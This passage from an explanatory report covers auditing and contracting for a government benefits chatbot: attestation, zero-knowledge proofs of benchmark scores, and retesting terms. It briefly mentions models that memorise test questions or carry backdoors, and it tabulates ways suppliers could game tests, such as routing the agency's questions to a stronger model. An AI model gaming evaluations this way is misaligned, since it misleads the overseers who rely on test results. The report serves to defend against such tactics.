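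Software may make such access easier to grant. Under one proposal, auditors would write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the finished tests would then run on the real ones. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing across organisations. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. They will use OpenMined's PySyft. Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains that PySyft lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, but it is still research, and a benefits agency cannot yet order it as a service.

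### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how an outsider can check what software is running inside it, using a process called remote attestation. The processor takes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded. It combines the hash with a fresh number from the outsider, so that nobody can reuse an old report, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

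Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses attestation for benchmarks:

1. The secure environment starts up, and the developer and the auditor each check its signed report.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions and scoring program.
3. The environment runs the test and releases only the overall score.
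4. It signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, questions and scoring program, and publishes the statement in a public log.
5. When the model later serves users, another secure environment checks that its fingerprint matches before it answers.

The signed statement establishes which model got which score on which test. The developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights, so the agency could test a hosted system without exposing its questions to the supplier. The later check also guards against substitution. For the benefits assistant, the fingerprint would have to cover the instructions and rule store too, and it would change with every update to the rules. If caseworkers mark the answers, the answers have to leave the secure environment.

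Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype, and researchers have found ways to attack several such systems. The parties can run the test on more than one maker's hardware and decide later which result to believe, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in a version compressed to four bits per weight. Generating 100,000 tokens on protected processors cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar unprotected ones and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). At 300 tokens an answer, a 628-case test would cost about $11 in computing but take more than a day. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9 percent on a GPU. The system can certify that one is a compressed copy of the other, but a score measured on the compressed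 model applies only to that model.

Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce the extra cost to about five times. In 2025 this protection did not cover models spread across several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. Liang Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that the approach ties a provider to particular chips and excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

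With a zero-knowledge proof, a supplier can convince anyone that a computation gave a certain result without revealing some of the inputs, in this case the weights. It relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker's word. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, set out the steps for proving a benchmark score:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that it can't later match to different ones.
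2. It translates the model into a long list of equations that hold only if every step of the computation is right.
3. It runs the model on the test questions and generates a proof for each answer.
4. It publishes all the proofs together, or makes a further proof that reveals only the score.
5. Later, a customer can choose any answer and ask for proof that it came from the committed model.

The fourth step can also be done without revealing the exact score. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a design in which the proof compares the result with a threshold, so a supplier could show only that its model reached the pass mark.

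Checking a proof takes far less work than making it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the sumcheck protocol, one of the main techniques. Much of a language model's work is adding up products of numbers. To check that a sum of 2^*n* terms has the stated value, the checker sends a random number in each of *n* rounds, and the developer's reply halves the remaining problem. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a false total is almost certain to fail the check.

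The computation needed for proofs has dropped quickly. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) described it as prohibitive and cited a system that took 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. A year later, Anthropic and academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which handles the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Two other recent systems involve different compromises. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) resembles an acceptance test, because an auditor chooses inputs and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. However, its published timings cover only part of the computation. *Sable* (2026) works on a 32-billion-parameter model but does not yet hide the weights.

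| System | Largest language model in the published timings (parameters) | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250 thousand | 46 minutes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 0.4 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT*, 2026 | 13 billion | 0.26 seconds |
| *Sable*, 2026 | 32 billion | About 0.02 seconds |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active for each token | About 0.01 seconds |

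The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, which takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. At those rates, the supplier would need about 1.6 hours on one GPU to produce proofs for 628 requests, and the agency would need about three hours to check them.

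The proofs would not cover the agency's assistant as it runs today. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at once, which a few pages of benefit rules would exceed. FlashProve also covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely word. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched that version's top choice at every word, so an honest supplier running the model normally could fail the check. Anthropic verified the protocol with a formal proof system but does not promise that its paper, its formal protocol and the running code agree, so buyers also have to trust the software.

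*FlashProve-Next*, an independent follow-up, aims to cover the model that suppliers actually run. It does this by proving a random sample of the computing steps. If a share *σ* of the work is faulty, the probability that *k* samples all miss it is (1 − *σ*)^*k*. With *σ* = 0.5 and 105 samples, even a supplier that could try 2^64 times would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing with faulty work.

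But at that setting, a supplier could skip just under half of the work on every answer and stay within the rules. Lowering the limit to a tenth raises the number of samples across three kinds of check from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Song reports a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters that took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the method is far from the scale of FlashProve.

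### Valid proofs of misleading scores

A supplier can prove a score on a bad test as easily as on a good one. If the answer key contains last year's hours limit, the proof will show only that the assistant's answers match last year's rules. South and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A proof also doesn't rule out that the model memorised the questions, or that the supplier tested 20 variants and proved only the best score. The proof can also be valid even if the committed model has a backdoor.

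The agency can prevent some of this by having the supplier commit to the model before the agency draws the questions. The supplier then can't train on those questions or choose a variant that happens to suit them. For free-text answers, the proof would only have to show that the committed model produced them, and caseworkers could mark them as usual.

An agency that runs its own acceptance test gains little from proof of the score, because it has already seen the answers. Proofs and attestation are more useful for tests it can't run, such as one that uses another agency's confidential records, and for checking that claimants get the model that passed. Neither shows whether the test questions represent what claimants need to know. Until this evidence becomes cheaper and covers whole assistants, most agencies will help claimants more by spending the money on better test questions and reviews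 of real conversations.

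## Contract terms for retesting, changes and failure

The benefits agency's acceptance test covers one version of the assistant at one time, but the contract may run for three years. In those years the developer will probably retire the model, the government will change the benefit rules, and claimants will ask things nobody thought to test. Before signing, the agency needs to agree terms with the supplier that let it keep testing and that set out what happens after a failure.

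### A draft for the benefits assistant

A short set of terms might read:

Before the award, each bidder's assistant must answer 50 questions that no bidder has seen. The agency will accept the supplier's assistant and pay the set-up fee once it passes the 628-case test with at most two serious errors. An annex lists the model version, instructions and filters that passed, and the scoring rule for every later test. The supplier must give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions or filters, and keep the old version running meanwhile. It may correct the rule store or repair a dangerous fault at once, but must report this within one working day. The agency may retest the assistant at any time with new questions, under the same rule as the acceptance test. Every half-year, caseworkers will mark 628 real conversations, and if they find three serious errors, the agency will retest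 the assistant. The agency will hold back a tenth of each monthly fee and release it at the end of the half-year, unless the assistant has failed a retest. After a failed retest, the supplier has 30 days to repair the assistant at its own expense. If the assistant then fails another retest, the agency may end the contract. The agency may suspend the assistant immediately if it discloses a claimant's data or is likely to cause serious harm.

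The demonstration only screens out very poor products. An assistant that makes serious errors in 10 percent of cases has about a 0.5 percent chance of answering 50 questions without one, while an assistant that makes them in 1 percent of cases has about a 60 percent chance.

The 30 days' notice gives the agency just enough time for a retest. Writing 628 new questions and marking the answers takes about 520 staff hours, or 26 days for four caseworkers working only on the retest for 35 hours a week.

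A supplier could game each of these terms as written.

| Term | How a supplier could game it | What the agency should add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Demonstration | Use a more expensive model than it plans to deliver | The bid names the model, and the acceptance test uses the same one |
| 2. Acceptance | Resubmit a bad system until it passes by luck | At most two attempts, on different questions, which leaves a bad system about a 10 percent chance |
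| 3. Fixed version | List only the model's general name, which the developer can move to a new version | A dated version, or a record of the assistant's typical outputs on the day it passed |
| 4. Notice | Present a switch to a cheaper model as an emergency repair | A retest after every emergency change to the model |
| 5. Retest | Recognise the agency's account and send its questions to a better model | The agency sends its questions through the public website |
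| 6. Live sample | Refer every hard question to a caseworker, so that the assistant can't get it wrong | A limit on unnecessary referrals |
| 7. Payment | Make an effort only in the weeks before the money is due | A sample spread evenly over the six months |
| 8. Remedies | Correct only the answers that failed | New questions for every retest |

An agency can misuse the terms too. If it runs short of money, it could delay the acceptance test or mark harshly to get out of the contract. The supplier can reasonably ask that the assistant count as accepted if the agency gives no result within 45 days, that an outside adviser settle disputes over marking, and that the agency keep paying during a suspension that turns out to be unfounded.

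### Sampling live conversations

Complaints are a poor measure of how often the assistant misleads people, because a claimant who gets a wrong answer usually doesn't know it. The agency has to review conversations that nobody complained about. The agency's own software should pick about 105 of these a month at random, so the supplier can't influence which ones caseworkers see. The contract has to give the agency access to the conversations, and staff should remove names before marking the conversations.

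If the assistant's serious error rate rises to 1 percent, caseworkers will find the third error after about 300 sampled conversations on average, or nearly three months. At 100,000 conversations a year, about 240 claimants will have received a serious error by then. An automatic reviewer that flags risky conversations for caseworkers to read could shorten the delay, but the agency should count the flagged conversations separately from the random sample, or it will overestimate the error rate.

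The agency discovers some errors only later, for example when it finds that it has overpaid someone who followed the assistant's advice. Staff who handle overpayments can check whether the claimant used the assistant and, if so, add the case to the evidence for a retest.

Under the draft terms, the agency can end the contract only after three failures in a row: a bad live sample, a failed retest and a second failed retest after the repair period. This protects good suppliers from bad luck. The figures in the table are based on an error rate that stays the same throughout, including after the supplier has tried to repair the assistant.

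| True rate of serious errors | Chance of failing one 628-case check | Chance of all three failures in one half-year | Chance of this happening within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 13% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% | 78% |
| 1% | 95% | 86% | Almost certain |

A supplier whose assistant makes serious errors in 0.5 percent of cases is within the 1 percent limit but would probably lose the contract. Bidders should know before they sign that they need to get close to 0.2 percent, or negotiate a longer test that allows more errors.

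The same reasoning favours withholding money only after a failed retest. Suppose the monthly fee is $50,000 and $30,000 is at stake each half-year. If a bad live sample alone forfeited that $30,000, a supplier with a 0.2 percent error rate would lose about $4,000 on average and would raise its price accordingly. Requiring a failed retest as well cuts the average loss to about $530, while a supplier with a 1 percent error rate still loses about $27,000.

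### The US government's language-model clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the US government's shared purchasing, has written a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for contracts that involve language models. GSA released drafts in March and June 2026, and the current version took effect on October 19.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government test a supplier's system at any time "using its own benchmarks". The tests would have run on the system as deployed to government users, and the supplier would have had to provide software tools to automate them. The draft classed the test questions as government data, which suppliers could not use to train models, and let the government keep them secret. These terms would have covered much of what a buyer needs for a held-out test.

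Beyond testing, the draft also banned all foreign AI components, gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA dropped the licence and the ban on refusals in June and softened the ban on foreign components.

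| | March draft | June draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI capabilities in general | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data directly |
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system is truthful and neutral | The supplier must ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
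| Government tests | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but the government must reveal its methods if it uses the results to end a contract | Automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors |
| Suspension | Until the supplier has dealt with the problem | Until the supplier has dealt with the problem | "At any time" |
| Replacing a model | Reasonable effort to give access to the new model 15 or 30 days before the old one goes | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice, or five business days after a developer announces that it is retiring the model |
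| A change that makes the system worse | Notice within seven days of identifying it | The same | The same |
| Supplier's share of the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

The final column draws on two accounts of the current clause, Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its own purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service. A standard licence that forbids customers to test the product could not stop the government from assessing it.

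The current clause also helps buyers of AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that reasons, searches or acts in several steps must make a summary of its recorded steps available. But a summary might not show whether an agent opened a payslip, and Mondaq (2026) reports that GSA removed metadata and logs from the definition of government-owned data. An agency that wants complete logs should ask for them separately.

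#### What an agency still has to write

The March draft contained no pass mark, number of test cases or scoring rule, and none appears in these accounts of the current clause. The omission is understandable because the clause has to suit everything from a document editor to a claims agent, but it means the government can run an assessment, get a result of 93 percent and have no agreed way to decide whether the supplier has failed. The agency placing the order has to set these terms itself. Otherwise, its only strong response is to suspend the service, which also takes it away from its users.

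The duty to report a decline also has a weakness. The seven days begin when the supplier identifies a change that has made the answers worse, so a supplier that never measures its answers has nothing to report. The agency can get around this by sampling live conversations itself.

### What suppliers objected to and what they won

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most companies that sell to the government build on another company's model and often learn of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. Suppliers cannot negotiate the large developers' terms, so they could be liable for breaking a promise they had no means of keeping. The Coalition asked that suppliers be required to report only what they know or could reasonably discover.

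The Coalition also objected to the wording of the standards, arguing that no current language model can meet an absolute duty to be truthful and that nobody had defined a test for "ideological dogmas". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft required written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ended a contract. The draft set no minimum time for this, and the Coalition suggested 30 or 60 days.

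Small software firms were most worried about secret tests. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents them, argued that a supplier might work hard to comply and still lose its contract because it had read a vague principle differently from the government. Firms would raise their prices to cover that risk or avoid government contracts. The association accepted that suppliers who know the exact tests might build for those tests alone, so it asked for a general description of the benchmarks, fixed when the parties sign. That seems a fair compromise, and a published blueprint like those NIST uses would provide the description.

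GSA made substantial concessions to suppliers. It replaced the absolute duty of truthfulness with reasonable efforts and capped the cost of removing a system. The June draft required suppliers to report any known breach within 72 hours, however trivial. The current clause requires them to report only material violations, within 72 hours of learning about them. Suppliers now have to pass terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. They can use existing security certificates as evidence of their checks on subcontractors, although these certificates don't show whether an assistant gives correct answers.

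Suppliers lost on suspension, which no longer requires an unresolved performance problem, and they remain responsible for models they don't control. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports relief that most of the "unbiased AI principles" had gone. GSA could not drop the subject entirely, because the principles come from a July 2025 executive order that OMB put into effect with its memo M-26-04. The government can still assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", but suppliers can't prepare for this assessment because the government has not defined the term. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will that she did not know exactly what it meant.

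### Model clauses and a standard from elsewhere

Public buyers can attach the European Union's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, to an ordinary contract. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter one is for the rest. The clauses cover risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and audits, and the parties use an annex to set the required accuracy and how to measure it. They deliberately leave out acceptance, payment and liability. A buyer who used the clauses for the benefits assistant could put the pass mark in the annex, but would still have to write terms 2, 7 and 8 of the draft above.

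IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers the buying process, from defining the problem and evaluating suppliers to negotiating and monitoring the contract. It can help an agency decide who should do each job and when, but it doesn't supply the test.

### How buyers have fared

In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that four federal agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. GAO studied 13 of these purchases, involving 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Officials said that their agencies' policies did not require them to collect lessons. GAO concluded that the agencies were therefore missing chances to reuse good contract terms, including testing requirements, and to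 avoid repeating mistakes. One of the four, GSA, was drafting its AI clause at the time. All four agreed to change their policies.

GAO also found that suppliers sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had not set any requirements for it. Without requirements, an agency has no basis for setting a pass mark and may end up judging the product by whatever the supplier chooses to measure. Some agencies bought AI as a continuing service, which needs more than a single acceptance test. GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they don't show how common these problems are. The contracts also predate OMB's current guidance on buying AI, M-25-22, issued in April 2025.

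An older and much worse example is MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency began using in October 2013 to detect fraud by people claiming benefits. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and sent questionnaires to people whose figures didn't match, often through online accounts they no longer checked. If they didn't reply within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The agency then demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds.

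The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automatic decisions and found that 93 percent were wrong. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

With an error rate that high, a random sample of two decisions would have had a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one false accusation. A caseworker who checked 20 decisions a month would have found the problem within weeks. But MiDAS would have looked like a success if the agency had specified it by the number of fraud cases it detected. MiDAS also treated silence as an admission, much as a badly specified assistant might treat missing information as a "no". Stronger remedies against the supplier would not have been enough, because the agency had let the system decide cases without human review.

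### Does the law already require continuing evaluation?

In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US law already gives public bodies the duty and the authority to keep evaluating the AI they use. They begin with a law school that nearly signed a licence for a new AI product. The licence prohibited any "test or review" of the system, although the school employed experts in that kind of work.

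A federal agency could not properly accept such a term for an important system. OMB's memo M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. M-25-22 calls for quality-assurance surveillance plans, which set measurable outcomes that government staff actively help check. Ho and colleagues relate these memos to older laws. The Government Performance and Results Act requires federal agencies to set goals and report on them, the Evidence Act requires them to plan evaluations of their programmes, and purchasing law has long let buyers inspect what they pay for. On this view, an agency doesn't need a new AI statute to sample live conversations.

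Ho and colleagues want these evaluations to include pilots and randomised trials as well as benchmarks. The benefits agency could offer the assistant to a random half of the visitors to its website and later compare how many people in each half were overpaid. This would measure the assistant's effect on overpayments more directly than any set of test questions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 6 to 5 percent in the share overpaid, the agency would need about 8,150 claimants in each group. It would have to stop the trial if early cases showed that the assistant was harming people.

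The argument is strongest on authority, because a manager who is told that the agency has no right to retest a product can point to M-25-22. But a duty to evaluate doesn't ensure that anyone does it well, and Ho and colleagues themselves identify independence and funding as the main obstacles. OMB memos are also easy to replace. The second Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's memos on using and buying AI, though it kept much of their approach to testing. The federal rules also don't bind cities, private companies or, in most cases, state agencies, so these buyers have to negotiate for the same rights.

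#### Cost

Marking the live samples for the benefits assistant would take about 420 staff hours a year, and one full retest would add about 520, for a total of more than half a full-time job. The agency can halve the marking time for the live samples by having one caseworker mark everything and a second check only the answers that look wrong, but this would miss some errors. Even the reduced marking would be excessive for an assistant that only tells people when the office is open. M-25-21 similarly reserves its stricter requirements for high-impact uses, and the claims agent is more likely to need them than the benefits assistant.

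#### Bargaining power

A small agency can't make a large developer announce its updates, but several of the draft terms need only the supplier's signature. Under these terms, the agency can question the assistant through its own website, read its claimants' conversations, withhold payment and take the assistant offline. If the agency has to give something up in negotiation, losing the notice of changes would do less harm than losing the right to test, because regular testing will reveal many of the changes that matter.

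Asking for a change in terms can also work better than buyers expect. The law school got the ban on testing removed at the last minute, and Ho and colleagues suggest that the ban may have been boilerplate. For terms that need the developer's agreement, the Coalition proposed that GSA negotiate directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those that accept the government's conditions. State and local buyers could also use this list, or negotiate through a joint contract.

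#### Bidders who stay away

The greatest risk of strict terms is that capable firms don't bid, and small firms are the most likely to drop out. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that such firms often lack the lawyers to interpret vague requirements. The objections to GSA's drafts were mostly about uncertainty: undisclosed standards, a liability cap left blank and no deadline for repairs. An agency can remove much of that uncertainty without lowering its pass mark by publishing the scoring rule and the chance of failing at each error rate, capping the supplier's liability, and setting a deadline for repairs.

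Some bidders will still decline, and the agency should find out why before it weakens the terms. If they object to the amount they would owe in the unlikely event of termination, a lower cap may bring them back. A bidder that objects to caseworkers reading a random sample of the assistant's answers would probably have served claimants badly.
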